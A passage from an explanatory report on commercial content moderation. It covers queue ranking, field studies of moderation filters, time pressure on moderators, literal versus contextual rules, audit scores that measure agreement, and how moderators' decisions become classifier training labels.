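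In a second simulation, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but the software started without this information. A common learning method, which gives uncertain posts a favourable estimate, sent some of these posts to the queue. Another type always had more posts waiting, so moderators never reached the first type, and the software never learned over 100,000 periods that it was harmful. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose type the software had too little data on. Platforms that rank strictly by expected harm could have the same problem with a new kind of abuse.

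The model has limits, most of which Lykouris and Weng point out. It assumes that moderators never make mistakes, that the software knows each post's lifetime in advance, and that the harmfulness of each type of post never changes. The posts were also synthetic. The model doesn't account for fairness either, since two identical posts can get different treatment because one arrived on a busy afternoon. Still, the argument against fixed thresholds doesn't depend on moderators being perfect. If anything, tired moderators who make mistakes are another reason to be careful about what goes into the queue.

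*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a platform's whole strategy, adjusting a mix of interventions over time as their effects become visible. The results again come from simulated platforms, where this approach produced the lowest overall losses in two scenarios and helped the platform recover from a sudden shock.

Meta has also started using language models to remove posts from review queues when the models are highly confident that no rule has been broken, which leaves moderators more time for likelier violations, according to its report for the first quarter of 2025. In the worked example, a model that correctly discarded half of the permitted posts would cut the 59 hours to about 32. Any rule-breaking post it discarded by mistake would become a miss that no moderator could notice. Meta has since been experimenting with adding more advanced AI to its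 enforcement, as its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains.

### What happened when people worked with filters

Field studies of these arrangements are scarce. The most detailed one took place at Gram Vaani, a social enterprise in India that runs forums where people use ordinary telephones to record messages for others to hear. Its moderators listen to about 1,000 recordings a day, many of them blank. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (Khullar, Burnwal and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier that rejected blank recordings before a moderator heard them. The classifier did not check for hate speech or any other rule violation.

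Over the 33-day study, 13 moderators timed their own work with stopwatches. With the filter, they spent 13% less time on recordings they rejected, a modest gain for a classifier that had been 98.5% accurate in testing. The moderators explained that they could already spot a blank recording quickly by looking at the picture of its sound wave. The filter mostly saved them the wait for the download. Automating the easiest decisions removes many items from a queue but may not save moderators much work.

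Moderators rejected 35% of recordings in the phase with the filter and 61% in the phase without it. The rate should be lower with the filter if it kept blank recordings from reaching them. But the two phases covered different recordings, and Khullar and colleagues didn't assign recordings to the phases at random, so the filter may not account for all of the difference. The classifier also performed 3 to 4% worse in actual use than in testing.

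One moderator recalled facing 500 recordings a day early in the Covid-19 pandemic and said that the long queue made the team anxious, which the filter also helped to relieve. When Khullar and colleagues later let the moderators divide their time as they liked, the moderators used some of the time automation had saved to write more full transcripts. The speech recognition behind those transcripts dates from 2021 and is surely out of date, but moderators may still use saved time in the same way.

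Another approach lets people choose where to trust the classifier, instead of applying one threshold everywhere. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for a classifier that detected toxic comments. Workers searched for a word, looked at how the classifier had judged comments containing it, and added the word to a list if the judgements seemed reliable. The system then acted only on comments that contained a listed word and that the classifier labelled toxic.

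These combined rules had higher precision than the classifier alone, even when the classifier had been trained on a different kind of comment from those it was judging. But they outperformed keyword rules alone only when it had been trained on similar comments. This is a reason for caution if a platform wants to use a classifier trained on one community or language in another. The experiment measured precision and how many comments the rules covered, but included little analysis of the toxic comments they missed, and the participants were not professional moderators.

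Volunteer moderators on Reddit were already writing keyword rules by hand for AutoModerator, a tool that can delete a comment containing a given word or report it for a person to check. In effect, they set their own upper and lower thresholds. In an earlier study summarised by Lai and colleagues, Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 of these moderators and found that the tool made moderation more efficient but also changed the work and could create unnecessary tasks. The moderators also needed better ways to check how their rules were performing.

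Unlike paid moderators, volunteer moderators can switch off a bad filter. Lai and colleagues once ran a version of their own classifier on a Reddit forum to report comments it predicted were toxic. It raised so many false alarms that the forum's moderators asked the researchers to shut it down.

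## How moderators apply written rules in seconds

Paid moderators have to judge whatever posts the software sends them, often in about 20 seconds each. In that time they must understand the post, find the rule that fits and choose an action. Employers also count how many posts moderators review, and some base part of moderators' pay on that number.

### A single decision

Suppose a user posts a video of her friend falling into a swimming pool, and the friend jokingly comments "I'm going to kill you". A classifier scores the comment as a possible threat, and it goes to a moderator in another country. The rest of this example is a composite, because workplaces differ and no single study documents every step.

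A moderator sees a comment with the word "kill" highlighted in yellow. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*, found that review tools often show a post without the conversation around it, so the moderator may not see the accompanying video or the laughing replies.

Moderators can usually tell from the queue which rule to try first. At the vendors that Ahmad studied in India, moderators worked through queues for particular problems, such as hate speech or spam, and their assignments were mostly arbitrary. A moderator who sees a comment in a queue for threats will probably start with the definition of a threat. If she saw the same comment in a bullying queue, she might start with a different definition and perhaps reach a different result.

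If the vendor's contract allows more than tagging, she may be able to delete the comment or make it less visible. She can also pass some cases to a more senior colleague. If she knew about the swimming pool, she would leave the comment up, but the highlighted word may be the only evidence she has.

Moderators have made this kind of mistake with real posts. Gizmodo describes cases involving posts about abortion that used violent words rhetorically. Six of the seven moderators involved decided wrongly, according to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. None of the seven was in the United States. Meta couldn't tell the Board why the six decided as they did, because it doesn't require moderators to record their reasons.

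### Seconds per post

Moderators whom Chatterjee interviewed in India routinely had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is about 19 seconds per item without pauses, consistent with the university's figure of 15 to 20 seconds.

Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed 11 TikTok moderators and other trust and safety workers in London, with a trade union's support, before TikTok's layoffs there in August 2025. Their target was at first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or one every 21 seconds. The daily total may not have risen, since 172 an hour adds up to 1,000 videos in just under six hours.

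TikTok requires these moderators to watch the whole video, and they mostly play it at double speed. Even so, a three-minute video takes 90 seconds, which is more than the time allowed for four videos. They have one minute to check the guidelines and decide which rule applies, but using the full minute takes up nearly the time allowed for three videos.

Equidem, a human rights organisation that investigates labour abuses, reports the shortest times. A moderator in Colombia, whose employer worked for Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance, said he had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at an average of 7 to 12 seconds each. Equidem investigator Eiffel Abedin quotes him in *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an article for the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

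For its report, *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), Equidem interviewed 113 workers, including both moderators and data labellers, in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. A published summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, dates the interviews to August to October 2024. Forty-two of the workers worked for vendors serving Meta, 24 for vendors serving ByteDance and 17 for vendors serving OpenAI. The summary attributes the 7 to 12 seconds to workers in Colombia and Kenya but doesn't say how many, so the figure can't be generalized to all 113.

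The reported times also don't add up to a full shift, since 1,000 cases take only three hours and 20 minutes even at 12 seconds each. In an earlier account, Álvaro, a TikTok moderator in Bogotá, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) that he had about 15 seconds for each of 900 videos a day. But he worked seven hours excluding breaks, which would allow 28 seconds per video.

| Moderators | Target | Time per post, as reported | Time per post if the target fills the shift |
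|---|---|---|---|
| India, several platforms | 1,500 per shift | 15–20 seconds | 19 seconds |
| TikTok, London | 172 per hour | not given | 21 seconds |
| TikTok, Bogotá | 900 per day | about 15 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Meta and ByteDance vendor, Colombia | 700–1,000 per shift | 7–12 seconds | 29–41 seconds |

The last row assumes an eight-hour shift. Loading times, meetings and waits for new posts could explain part of the gap between the last two columns, and employers may count only the time a post is open on the screen. Abedin also says the Colombian moderator's queue consisted of images, which take less time than videos. So the 7 to 12 seconds is best read as the time some moderators say they have for a case, and roughly 20 to 40 seconds as the average time per case over a whole shift.

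Moderators in Bogotá could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary for missing the target, and sometimes just for returning late from a break. In London, time in the bathroom lowered a moderator's score for how much of her shift she spent working.

### How time pressure changes decisions

Chatterjee and her colleagues interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India in depth for *To let content be or not be* (2025, *New Media & Society*). They also watched them work by screen share, so they could compare what the moderators said with what they did. The moderators judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. Their training had been vague, and their employers expected at least 95% accuracy.

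Chatterjee and colleagues analyse the decisions as "sensemaking", a term from organisational research for how people settle on an explanation of an unclear situation that is good enough to act on. They identify four processes that combine in the final decision:

- pattern identification, or matching the post to ones the moderator has seen before;
- subjective perceptions, such as her own sense of what is offensive;
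- shared knowledge from the people she works with;
- process optimisation, or finding the quickest way through the task.

Experienced moderators then reuse what they have worked out. The study concludes that decisions are "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that a moderator looks for a decision that seems reasonable for the post in front of her and pays less attention to whether a colleague would decide the same way.

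The researchers argue that working conditions shape this process in three ways. One is that moderators choose efficient actions over appropriate ones. A woman who moderated audio for an Indian platform told them that reducing a post's visibility took too long, so she would never recommend it. It took four steps on her screen, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She skipped posts that needed reduced visibility, and some of them, including impersonations, often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them.

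The University of Queensland describes the opposite result on some platforms, where moderators were more likely to remove a post because that was quicker than making it less visible. The same two extra steps can therefore lead moderators to leave a post untouched or punish it too heavily. Policy staff intended neither outcome, and a count of removals would not reveal the cause. Moderators also did the quick cases first and left complicated ones waiting, which partly undoes the ranking of the queue.

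Another argument is that moderators decide without context even when the platform has hired them to supply it. A supervisor told one moderator to make sure no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. The researchers watched her remove the highlighted words without considering how the user had used them. A platform would count this as a human decision, although the software had in effect made it.

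The third argument is that insecure jobs make thorough judgement impossible. One freelance moderator's work group received a message that anyone who couldn't meet the targets could leave. Over time, moderators reduced long guidelines to short personal lists of "dos and don'ts", made up of clear violations they could recognise quickly. Such a list works well for an obvious scam but probably leaves out the exceptions that protect jokes and news reports.

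Sixteen interviews can't show how often any of this happens. The researchers also didn't compare the same moderators under easier targets, so the claim that pressure causes these shortcuts depends largely on the moderators' own explanations. Those explanations are believable, though, because the researchers could count the steps on the screen. They also saw one moderator remove words mechanically, which is more telling because she knew she was being watched and had a reason to be more careful than usual.

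Chatterjee and colleagues recommend remedies that would not require a new policy: giving every action the same number of steps, sorting queues by type of violation and building a quick-access rulebook into the software. Moderators have little say in these changes because platforms control the software standards.

In *Moderating in Obscurity*, Ahmad and Krzywdzinski (2022) treat moderation in India as a labour process, labour researchers' term for how employers turn hired time into finished work. In a shorter account, Ahmad writes that many of the moderators are "freshers" in their first job, with degrees in fields from engineering to media. They accept the work knowing little about it, partly because they hope it will lead to a career in information technology.

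A moderator's monthly target depends on the queue, the type of content and the size of the team. She can choose only among the decisions the client's policy prescribes. If she wants better pay or more skilled work, she usually has to ask her manager individually, and managers often dismiss such requests. Some moderators change employers instead, building what Ahmad and Krzywdzinski call "career staircases". They probably take with them some of the informal knowledge that helped their colleagues apply the rules.

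### From public rules to decision trees

Enforcement guidelines replace broad terms in the public rules, such as "attack", with features a moderator can look for in a post. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists writing these guidelines among the preparations for enforcement, along with training moderators and classifiers.

The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) contains unusually detailed information about one such guideline. At the time, Meta's public rule prohibited "unqualified behavioral statements" that portrayed people with a protected characteristic, such as their sex, as violent or sexual criminals. The internal guidelines defined what counted as qualified and unqualified. As a decision tree, the parts the Board described look roughly like this:

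1. Does the post attribute violent or sexual crimes to people on the basis of a protected characteristic? If not, this rule doesn't apply.
2. Does it use statistics, refer to individuals or describe direct experience? If so, the statement is qualified and can stay.
3. Does it explicitly attribute the behaviour to all or most of the group? If so, remove it.
4. Is it still unclear whether the statement is qualified? Remove it.

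In the Board's case, a woman in Sweden had posted a recording of another woman describing a violent relationship. The caption said that men murder, rape and abuse women "all the time, every day". It also gave a helpline number and mentioned the international day against such violence. A classifier flagged the post. Two moderators reviewed it seven times in total, because of a software bug, an appeal and an additional check, and decided each time that it broke the rule.

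Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case. This time, the company read the caption together with the rest of the post and concluded that the user wanted to raise awareness. But its guidelines didn't include most of the clues it relied on, and instructed moderators to remove the statement if they were unsure. The Board found that this guidance made it "virtually impossible" for moderators to reach the right decision. The moderators may have followed the decision tree correctly, so the seven reviews are poor evidence that they were careless.

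The Board recommended that Meta update the guidance, and Meta's *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* lists this as "implementing in part".

Guidelines change for many reasons, including news events, rulings like this one and changes in company policy. A moderator in London told Gebrekidan that the rules changed every quarter. The published change log for Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy records some of the larger changes. An earlier version of the policy prohibited claims that a protected group was spreading the coronavirus, but the current version omits that clause.

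The earlier version also prohibited users from declaring their own intolerance or saying that they hated a protected group. Meta had applied that rule to a second post by the same Swedish user, in which a woman called herself a man-hater but added that she didn't hate all men. The current list of prohibited content includes neither kind of statement. A moderator still relying on an old list of dos and don'ts could remove a post that Meta now allows.

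### Local knowledge, colleagues and guesses

A moderator can't look up what a joke means in Portuguese or whether a nickname is affectionate, even in current and detailed guidelines. Moderators who share the user's language and background can often work this out themselves, but platforms don't always assign such people. One TikTok worker told Gebrekidan that Portuguese moderators who knew little or none of his language had used translation tools to review videos in it until TikTok hired native speakers. A translation can preserve the literal meaning of an insult but lose the affection or irony.

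Several of the people Roberts interviewed thought poorly of moderators in India, and some blamed cultural differences, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2019). These opinions come from elsewhere in the industry and aren't supported by a comparison of error rates. Time pressure could cause many of the same mistakes. A moderator in India who has 19 seconds to review a post from South America has little chance to look up a political reference she doesn't know.

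Moderators also fill gaps in the rules with advice from colleagues and supervisors. This advice can spread a sensible reading of an unclear rule, but it can also spread a crude shortcut, like the instruction to clear every yellow word. If each team develops its own habits, two vendors with identical guidelines may treat the same post differently.

When neither the guidelines nor colleagues help, moderators may guess what the user meant. Meta officially discourages this. It told the Oversight Board that it doesn't require its ordinary reviewers to infer intent, because doing so would invite "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". But some exceptions to its rules depend on intent, including the one for quoting a slur.

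### A slur quoted in order to condemn it

Suppose a mother posts that a man on the bus called her son a racial slur, and that no child should have to hear it. She spells out the slur. The software highlights it, and the post reaches a moderator through a hate speech queue.

Under a literal rule, the moderator only has to check whether the word is on the list of slurs. It is, so she removes the post in a few seconds. Under a contextual rule, she also has to work out who is using the word, whom it targets and whether the writer approves of it. The mother who wrote the post is repeating someone else's insult and objecting to it, so the moderator leaves the post up. The table compares how the two rules apply to this post and three others that contain the same word.

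| Post | Literal reading | Contextual reading |
|---|---|---|
| The mother reports and condemns the insult | Remove | Keep |
| A user calls another user the word | Remove | Remove |
| A user posts a screenshot of an abusive message, without comment | Remove | Keep if she is exposing the abuse, but the moderator may be unable to tell |
| A user writes that he would "never" call his neighbours the word, as a sneer | Remove | Remove, if the moderator notices the sarcasm |

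Meta's public rule for ordinary posts allows slurs in posts that condemn or report them if the speaker's intention is clear. If it isn't, the company may remove the post. In a decision about reclaimed slurs, the Oversight Board noted that users don't have to state their intention explicitly and pointed to contextual clues that someone is mentioning a slur to condemn it. The screenshot could therefore qualify for the exception without a caption. But a moderator who sees only the image, and whose employer discourages guessing, will probably remove it.

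Meta's advertising rules, also titled *Hateful Conduct*, ban slurs in every context, including those where the company would allow them in an ordinary post. This is a small burden on advertisers, since they can usually reword an advertisement. The mother could also have left out the word, but someone documenting racist abuse may need to show exactly what was said.

Moderators need some judgement to apply even the literal rule. Meta keeps separate slur lists for different markets, and the same word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another. The Oversight Board asked the company to explain whether a region's list applies only to posts from that region or also to posts about it from elsewhere.

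### The case for rigid rules

A platform has to get thousands of moderators, in many countries and on different shifts, to make the same decision about the same post. If each moderator judges intent individually, the outcome depends on who reviews the post. Moderators may also give the benefit of the doubt more readily to people who write and think as they do. A rule based on a post's visible features reduces both problems and is easier to teach to new staff. Under such a rule, users also have a harder time getting a slur past a moderator by pretending to condemn it.

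The accuracy a platform loses by using a literal rule depends on what is in the queue. In an invented example, moderators review 1,000 posts that contain a slur, 100 of which condemn it. If they perfectly apply a rule to remove every post containing the slur, they make 100 wrongful removals and no misses. If they instead judge the context and are right 85% of the time, they make 15 wrongful removals and 135 misses, which is more mistakes in total. Moderators who apply the literal rule perfectly also agree on every post, while two who judge context independently would agree on about 75% of them.

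If 300 of the posts condemn the slur, the literal rule makes 300 mistakes and contextual judgement still makes 150. The literal rule's mistakes all affect people objecting to the slur, many of whom may be its targets. A platform might reasonably accept more misses to avoid silencing them, or give moderators more time and context so that they are right more than 85% of the time.

More time doesn't settle every disagreement, though. The Oversight Board had the full text, Meta's written answers and public comments, and after long deliberation some members still thought that the Swedish caption broke the rule. Moderators who have 20 seconds are unlikely to agree with each other either.

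Platforms can also write context into rigid rules. A guideline could tell moderators to keep a post that repeats someone else's slur if the post also criticises the speaker or gives a helpline number. Moderators could check for these signs without guessing at anyone's thoughts. But each exception makes the guidelines longer, and moderators in the Indian study had already replaced long guidelines with their own lists. Platforms can't count on rigid rules to produce consistent decisions if moderators don't have time to look them up.

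## How decisions are audited and turned into training labels

In a quality audit, a second person re-checks some of a moderator's decisions, and the result can raise or lower her pay. Many of the same decisions also become training labels, so the next classifier can reproduce mistakes that the audit misses.

### From a sample to a score

Horacio Espinosa, who moderated Facebook in Barcelona for five years, had to label up to 500 posts a day, according to Biescas's *Horacio Espinosa, exmoderador de Facebook* (2026), an interview for the Spanish news agency EFE. At that rate, a moderator makes 2,500 decisions in a five-day week, far more than an employer can practically check.

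The quality team audits a sample of moderators' decisions. Employers often weight this sample towards topics that worry them, according to *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association. Unless they correct for this weighting, a moderator who handles difficult topics may score worse than an equally careful colleague.

An auditor, who may be another moderator or a member of a dedicated quality team, then makes a new decision on each sampled post. Besides wrongful removals and missed violations, she looks for cases where the moderator chose the wrong action or cited the wrong rule. If a moderator removes a racist threat under the rule on bullying, the post comes down but the decision can still count as a mistake. TSPA also lists technical errors, in which the moderator decided correctly on the information she had but the tool hid part of the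 post or failed to carry out the decision. A fair audit wouldn't count these against the moderator, but the auditor has to know what was on the moderator's screen.

Employers can also mix posts they have already judged into the ordinary queue, which TSPA calls reverse quality sampling. This lets them test every moderator on the same difficult cases, but it only works if moderators can't recognise the test posts. Disguising those posts is hard when a review normally includes the user's recent history. Old posts may also differ from what moderators see now.

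A moderator who thinks the auditor is wrong may be able to dispute the result, depending on the employer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) recommended that employers explain targets clearly and let moderators query them, which suggests that many moderators can't.

The accuracy score is the share of sampled decisions that are upheld. Espinosa reviewed his figures with his manager every week. He said that his accuracy had to stay at or above 95%, that some colleagues never got above 80%, and that he felt constantly under threat. A moderator with a low score can lose a bonus and, at the Indian vendors Ahmad studied, one who repeatedly missed targets could eventually lose her job.

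### Why the score measures agreement

The score is the share of sampled posts on which the moderator and the auditor agree. It equals the moderator's accuracy only if the auditor is always right.

Suppose the only question is whether a post breaks a rule. The moderator is right with probability a, the auditor is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability ab, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The expected score is

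ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a moderator and an auditor are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 90.25% of posts and both wrong on 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. Such a moderator will therefore usually miss a target of 95% agreement with the auditor.

The table also accounts for chance. It assumes the auditor checks 50 posts a week, an invented number, and the moderator must score at least 95%, which allows her two disagreements with the auditor.

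| Moderator is right | Auditor is right | Expected score | Chance of meeting the target in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 54% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 13% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 2% |
| 95%, with the same mistakes as the auditor | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Even a moderator who never makes a mistake misses the target almost every other week, because the auditor marks some of her correct decisions as wrong. To average more than 95%, she would have to make some of the same mistakes as the auditor. A higher target therefore gives moderators more reason to predict what the auditor would say rather than work out what the rule means.

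In practice, the moderator's and auditor's mistakes are probably not independent. They learn from the same guidelines, and an auditor who can see the moderator's decision may go along with it. These two effects raise the score without making anyone more accurate. When people choose among dozens of rules, two people who are both wrong may choose different wrong answers, so they agree slightly less often than the formula predicts.

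There is little direct evidence of moderators second-guessing auditors. Espinosa's account comes closest. He said the system seemed at first to evaluate his own decisions, but later measured his accuracy against the average. He didn't explain whether this meant his colleagues' average decision or their average score. If it was the average decision, a moderator who read a rule correctly while most of the team misread it would have lost points. The Indian moderator who cleared every yellow word from a profile because her supervisor wanted none left was also following a superior's expectations instead of the post's meaning.

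*Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), a Google paper, treats human error and subjective measurement as inherent in many audit procedures. Pinterest tries to reduce the problem by keeping agreement and correctness apart, as Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. For correctness, the company compares decisions with a "golden set" of posts that its policy specialists have labelled. For agreement, it uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance:

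κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The discount matters because few posts in a queue break a rule. In the earlier worked example, only 7.1% did. Two people who each flagged 7.1% of posts at random would agree on about 87% of them, so two moderators who agree on 95% of that queue have a kappa of only about 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Tian and colleagues point out that high agreement with low correctness means people are all making the same mistake, while low agreement suggests an unclear policy or poor training. An employer that only compares moderators with each other can't detect a shared mistake. Microsoft's *Reviewer training*, for instance, says that its auditing is meant to make sure reviewers apply policies consistently.

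A golden set can't reveal a bad rule, though, because the specialists judge each post by the written policy. A specialist who closely followed Meta's guidelines might well have agreed with all seven decisions against the Swedish post about violence against women, and it took an outside body to question them.

### Software that times and scores the work

The score is one of several numbers that employers collect about moderators. Aapti Institute's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study published by the German development agency GIZ, describes this as algorithmic management, the use of software for tasks that supervisors used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The study draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three meetings with workers, labour organisers, researchers and others, and focuses on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

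One expert described a 50-second limit per task and records of when people logged in and out and what they did besides work. Others said companies track breaks, idle time, mouse movements and keystrokes. Some employers evaluate whole teams and discipline them together, so a moderator who stops to think about a difficult post may also hurt her colleagues.

In many workplaces, the software gives figures to a human manager rather than making the final decision itself, as at Espinosa's weekly meetings. This matters to workers because a manager can respond to their requests. One expert knew of a firm where a worker under strain could ask a supervisor for a lighter load. Workers may have nobody to ask if software has replaced the supervisor.

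A participant in one of the meetings said that workers weren't allowed a single mistake. If an auditor is right about 95% of posts, even a moderator who made no mistakes would pass a weekly 50-post audit with no errors recorded only about one week in 13.

The study is better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are. Much of it is second-hand, it covers data labelling as well as moderation, and its material on team targets and lost bonuses comes from Equidem's investigation.

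Scoring can also penalize moderators for protecting themselves. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (2026) reports that moderators are allowed to skip some distressing posts, but each skip lowers their accuracy score and therefore their bonus. It doesn't name the employers that do this. Firdaous Fadili, who moderated for a large platform in Morocco for four months, told the newspaper that she had to start a timer for every break and that running over reduced her bonus. One of the Aapti Institute's experts described moderators who couldn't skip any posts.

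An employer that counts skipped posts as wrong decisions is measuring moderators' willingness to watch as well as their accuracy. Moderators who can't bear to finish a video may also guess instead of skipping it, since a guess has some chance of being right. The employer would then have less reliable labels for the kind of post it most needs to judge correctly.

Espinosa said that the most accurate moderators received more posts, and more violent ones. A platform has good reason to give its hardest cases to its best moderators, but under this arrangement, scoring well led to more exposure to violence.

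### How a decision becomes a label

When TikTok moderators mark a video for removal, they also record which policy it violates, and the company can use that information to train its systems, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022). Espinosa described Facebook's categories as a tree. He first chose a broad policy, such as hate speech, gambling or violence, and then worked through increasingly narrow labels.

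Engineers have to choose which of these decisions to use. They can only choose from reviewed posts, which are mostly ones that a classifier flagged or a user reported. Another copy of a familiar scam adds little, but a disputed joke may help the classifier distinguish two kinds of post that it has been confusing. Meta says that its current way of ranking the queue also improves its technology faster, so the ranking affects what the software learns as well as what moderators see.

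Engineers then clean the data, which may involve dropping decisions that followed a technical fault, replacing audited mistakes with the auditor's answer and deciding what to do when moderators disagree. They also have to deal with decisions made under old rules. In 2023, a moderator who removed a post for declaring hatred of men may have applied Meta's policy correctly, but the current policy no longer lists such statements, so that label could now teach a classifier to remove posts wrongly. Pinterest addresses this by tying every label to a fixed version of the policy.

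Some methods for cleaning labels estimate how reliable each labeller is and give the more reliable ones more weight. Tian and colleagues discuss these methods but have specialists decide the correct labels instead. This seems sensible, because a method that measures reliability by agreement with the majority will give the least weight to a moderator who is right when most of her colleagues are wrong.

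Training adjusts the software until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one group of engineers builds general models for recognising images or understanding text, and another adapts them to particular policies. A new classifier's scores often show low confidence at first, so moderators make the final decision. According to Meta, the classifier becomes more accurate after learning from thousands of these decisions.

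The classifier learns to predict how moderators will label a post. If they removed 80% of posts of a certain kind, a well-calibrated classifier will give similar posts a score of about 0.8, whether or not they break the rule. If a post's score leads to human review, the moderator's decision can become another training label.

### How a consistent mistake becomes a learned rule

Random mistakes do less damage in this process than consistent ones. Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts that quote a slur to condemn it, which the rules allow. If they make random mistakes on 10% of them, the training data will contain 900 labels for keeping these posts and 100 for removing them. The classifier will probably give such posts low scores and leave them up, so it can be more reliable on them than the moderators it learned from.

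If the moderators instead used the shortcut of removing any post that contained the slur, and removed 900 of the 1,000 posts, the classifier will score such posts at about 0.9. With an upper threshold of 0.85, the software will remove them automatically, so moderators will see few of them and produce few labels that could correct the mistake.

An ordinary test may not reveal this either. If engineers test the classifier on other decisions by the same moderators, it will agree with about 90% of the labels for these posts even though it is wrong about all of them.

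Matching software can spread a mistake without any training, because it also catches near-identical copies. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it, and a third image that looks almost the same but has two words changed, making the headline true. Software that matches too loosely will remove the true version along with the misleading one.

Appeals can bring some of these mistakes back to a moderator, but they mainly reveal wrongful removals, and TSPA warns that appealed decisions often differ from decisions as a whole. A platform can assess its mistakes better by having specialists review a random sample of automatic removals. If the moderators who started the shortcut review the sample, they may simply confirm the shortcut.

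### Why unflagged posts yield few labels

Misses are harder to correct because usually nobody reviews them. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) says the company relies on its reviewers where its technology misses something or needs more input. But someone first has to notice the miss, and users are unlikely to report a post in a private group whose members all enjoy it.

Searching for missed violations at random would take a lot of moderator time. In the earlier worked example, 975,600 of the 1,000,000 posts fell below the lower threshold, and 500 of those broke a rule. A moderator would have to read about 1,950 unflagged posts to find one violation. Collecting 100 examples would take about 195,000 reviews, or 542 hours at ten seconds each. Collecting the same number from the review queue would take about four hours.

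A classifier's recall can look far too high if engineers train and test it mostly on posts from the queue. In the example, the classifier flags 90% of all rule-breaking posts. If engineers tested it only on posts it had flagged, its measured recall would be 100%, because the test would contain none of the rule-breaking posts it missed.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that the EU law requires platforms to report accuracy but doesn't specify which posts to test or whose decisions count as correct. One company could compare its software with specialists on a random sample of posts, another could compare its own software with ordinary moderators on flagged posts, and both could report the result as accuracy.

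Pinterest's method of finding unfamiliar material takes fewer resources. It gathers candidates for its golden set from sources that include user reports and the samples it uses to measure prevalence. A program then estimates how much each candidate resembles posts already in the set, and the specialists label the least similar ones first. Because the program compares images, it could easily overlook an ordinary picture with a new coded insult in the caption. Pinterest also uses the set to evaluate moderators and software, which helps reveal weaknesses but doesn't by itself supply enough labels to correct them.

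### What moderators knew about the training

Horacio Espinosa, a Facebook moderator, said that nobody had told him he was training software, but he was certain of it in laSexta's Spanish television report *Horacio Espinosa, sobre su labor como moderador de Facebook*. He told the news agency EFE that managers kept calling the moderators heroes who were cleaning up the internet, and that some colleagues believed this completely while others thought they were "training a robot".

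He had inferred this from the work because the labels were extremely detailed, many of the pictures were harmless (some were of cats), and 2,000 people in one building couldn't review everything on Facebook. This doesn't prove that training was the purpose. Detailed labels also help a platform explain removals to users, and even a good classifier sends reviewers many harmless posts. But Meta explained in 2022 that its technology learned from reviewers' decisions, so Espinosa was right about how the company used such work, even if his reasons were weak.

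Some employers in India described moderation jobs as training-data work without mentioning moderation. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* summarises a 2026 report by The Guardian. Raina Singh took a job with an unclear description and at first checked short messages for scams. After six months, her employer moved her without notice to a project that involved removing child sexual abuse material. When she complained, her manager called it "God's work" because it kept children safe. Her employer later moved her to sorting pornography. When she raised concerns, she was told that her contract said "data annotation" and that this was data annotation. Another worker, Monsumi Murmu, classified about 800 videos and images a day that software had flagged as possible violations.

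Moderators in Barcelona thus learned too little about how Meta would use their labels, and Singh learned too little about what she would have to look at. Informed consent would require both kinds of information. But the reports describe only a few people, so they can't show how many others had a clearer explanation.

Covalen, a vendor in Dublin, moderates posts and labels data for Meta. One of its workers told Wired that the job was basically training the AI to replace them, according to Infobae's *Meta elimina más de 700 empleos asociados al entrenamiento de modelos* (2026). Covalen was planning to cut more than 700 jobs, about 500 of them held by data annotators who checked posts against Meta's rules and taught its software how to respond. It had already announced about 400 redundancies the previous November.

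Nicholas Bennett was among those losing their jobs. He had translated Japanese and French for almost three decades before losing most of that work to software and joining Covalen's annotation team in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta has also used moderators' past decisions to train language models that now review posts.

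It is harder to show that a particular group of moderators trained the software that replaced them. Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, but said it did so because Meta had ended the contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*. A union suing both companies calls the layoffs retaliation against workers who had asserted their rights. Tom Hegarty of Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports moderators in legal cases, told Rzeczpospolita that the idea of AI replacing moderators was either wishful thinking or a lie. He expects companies to move the work to countries with lower wages and worse conditions.

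Not every moderator objects to the idea. Fadili, who doesn't intend to return to moderating, told the same newspaper that it might be good for AI to do the job, because AI has no feelings.

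## How hard cases are escalated and how appeals work

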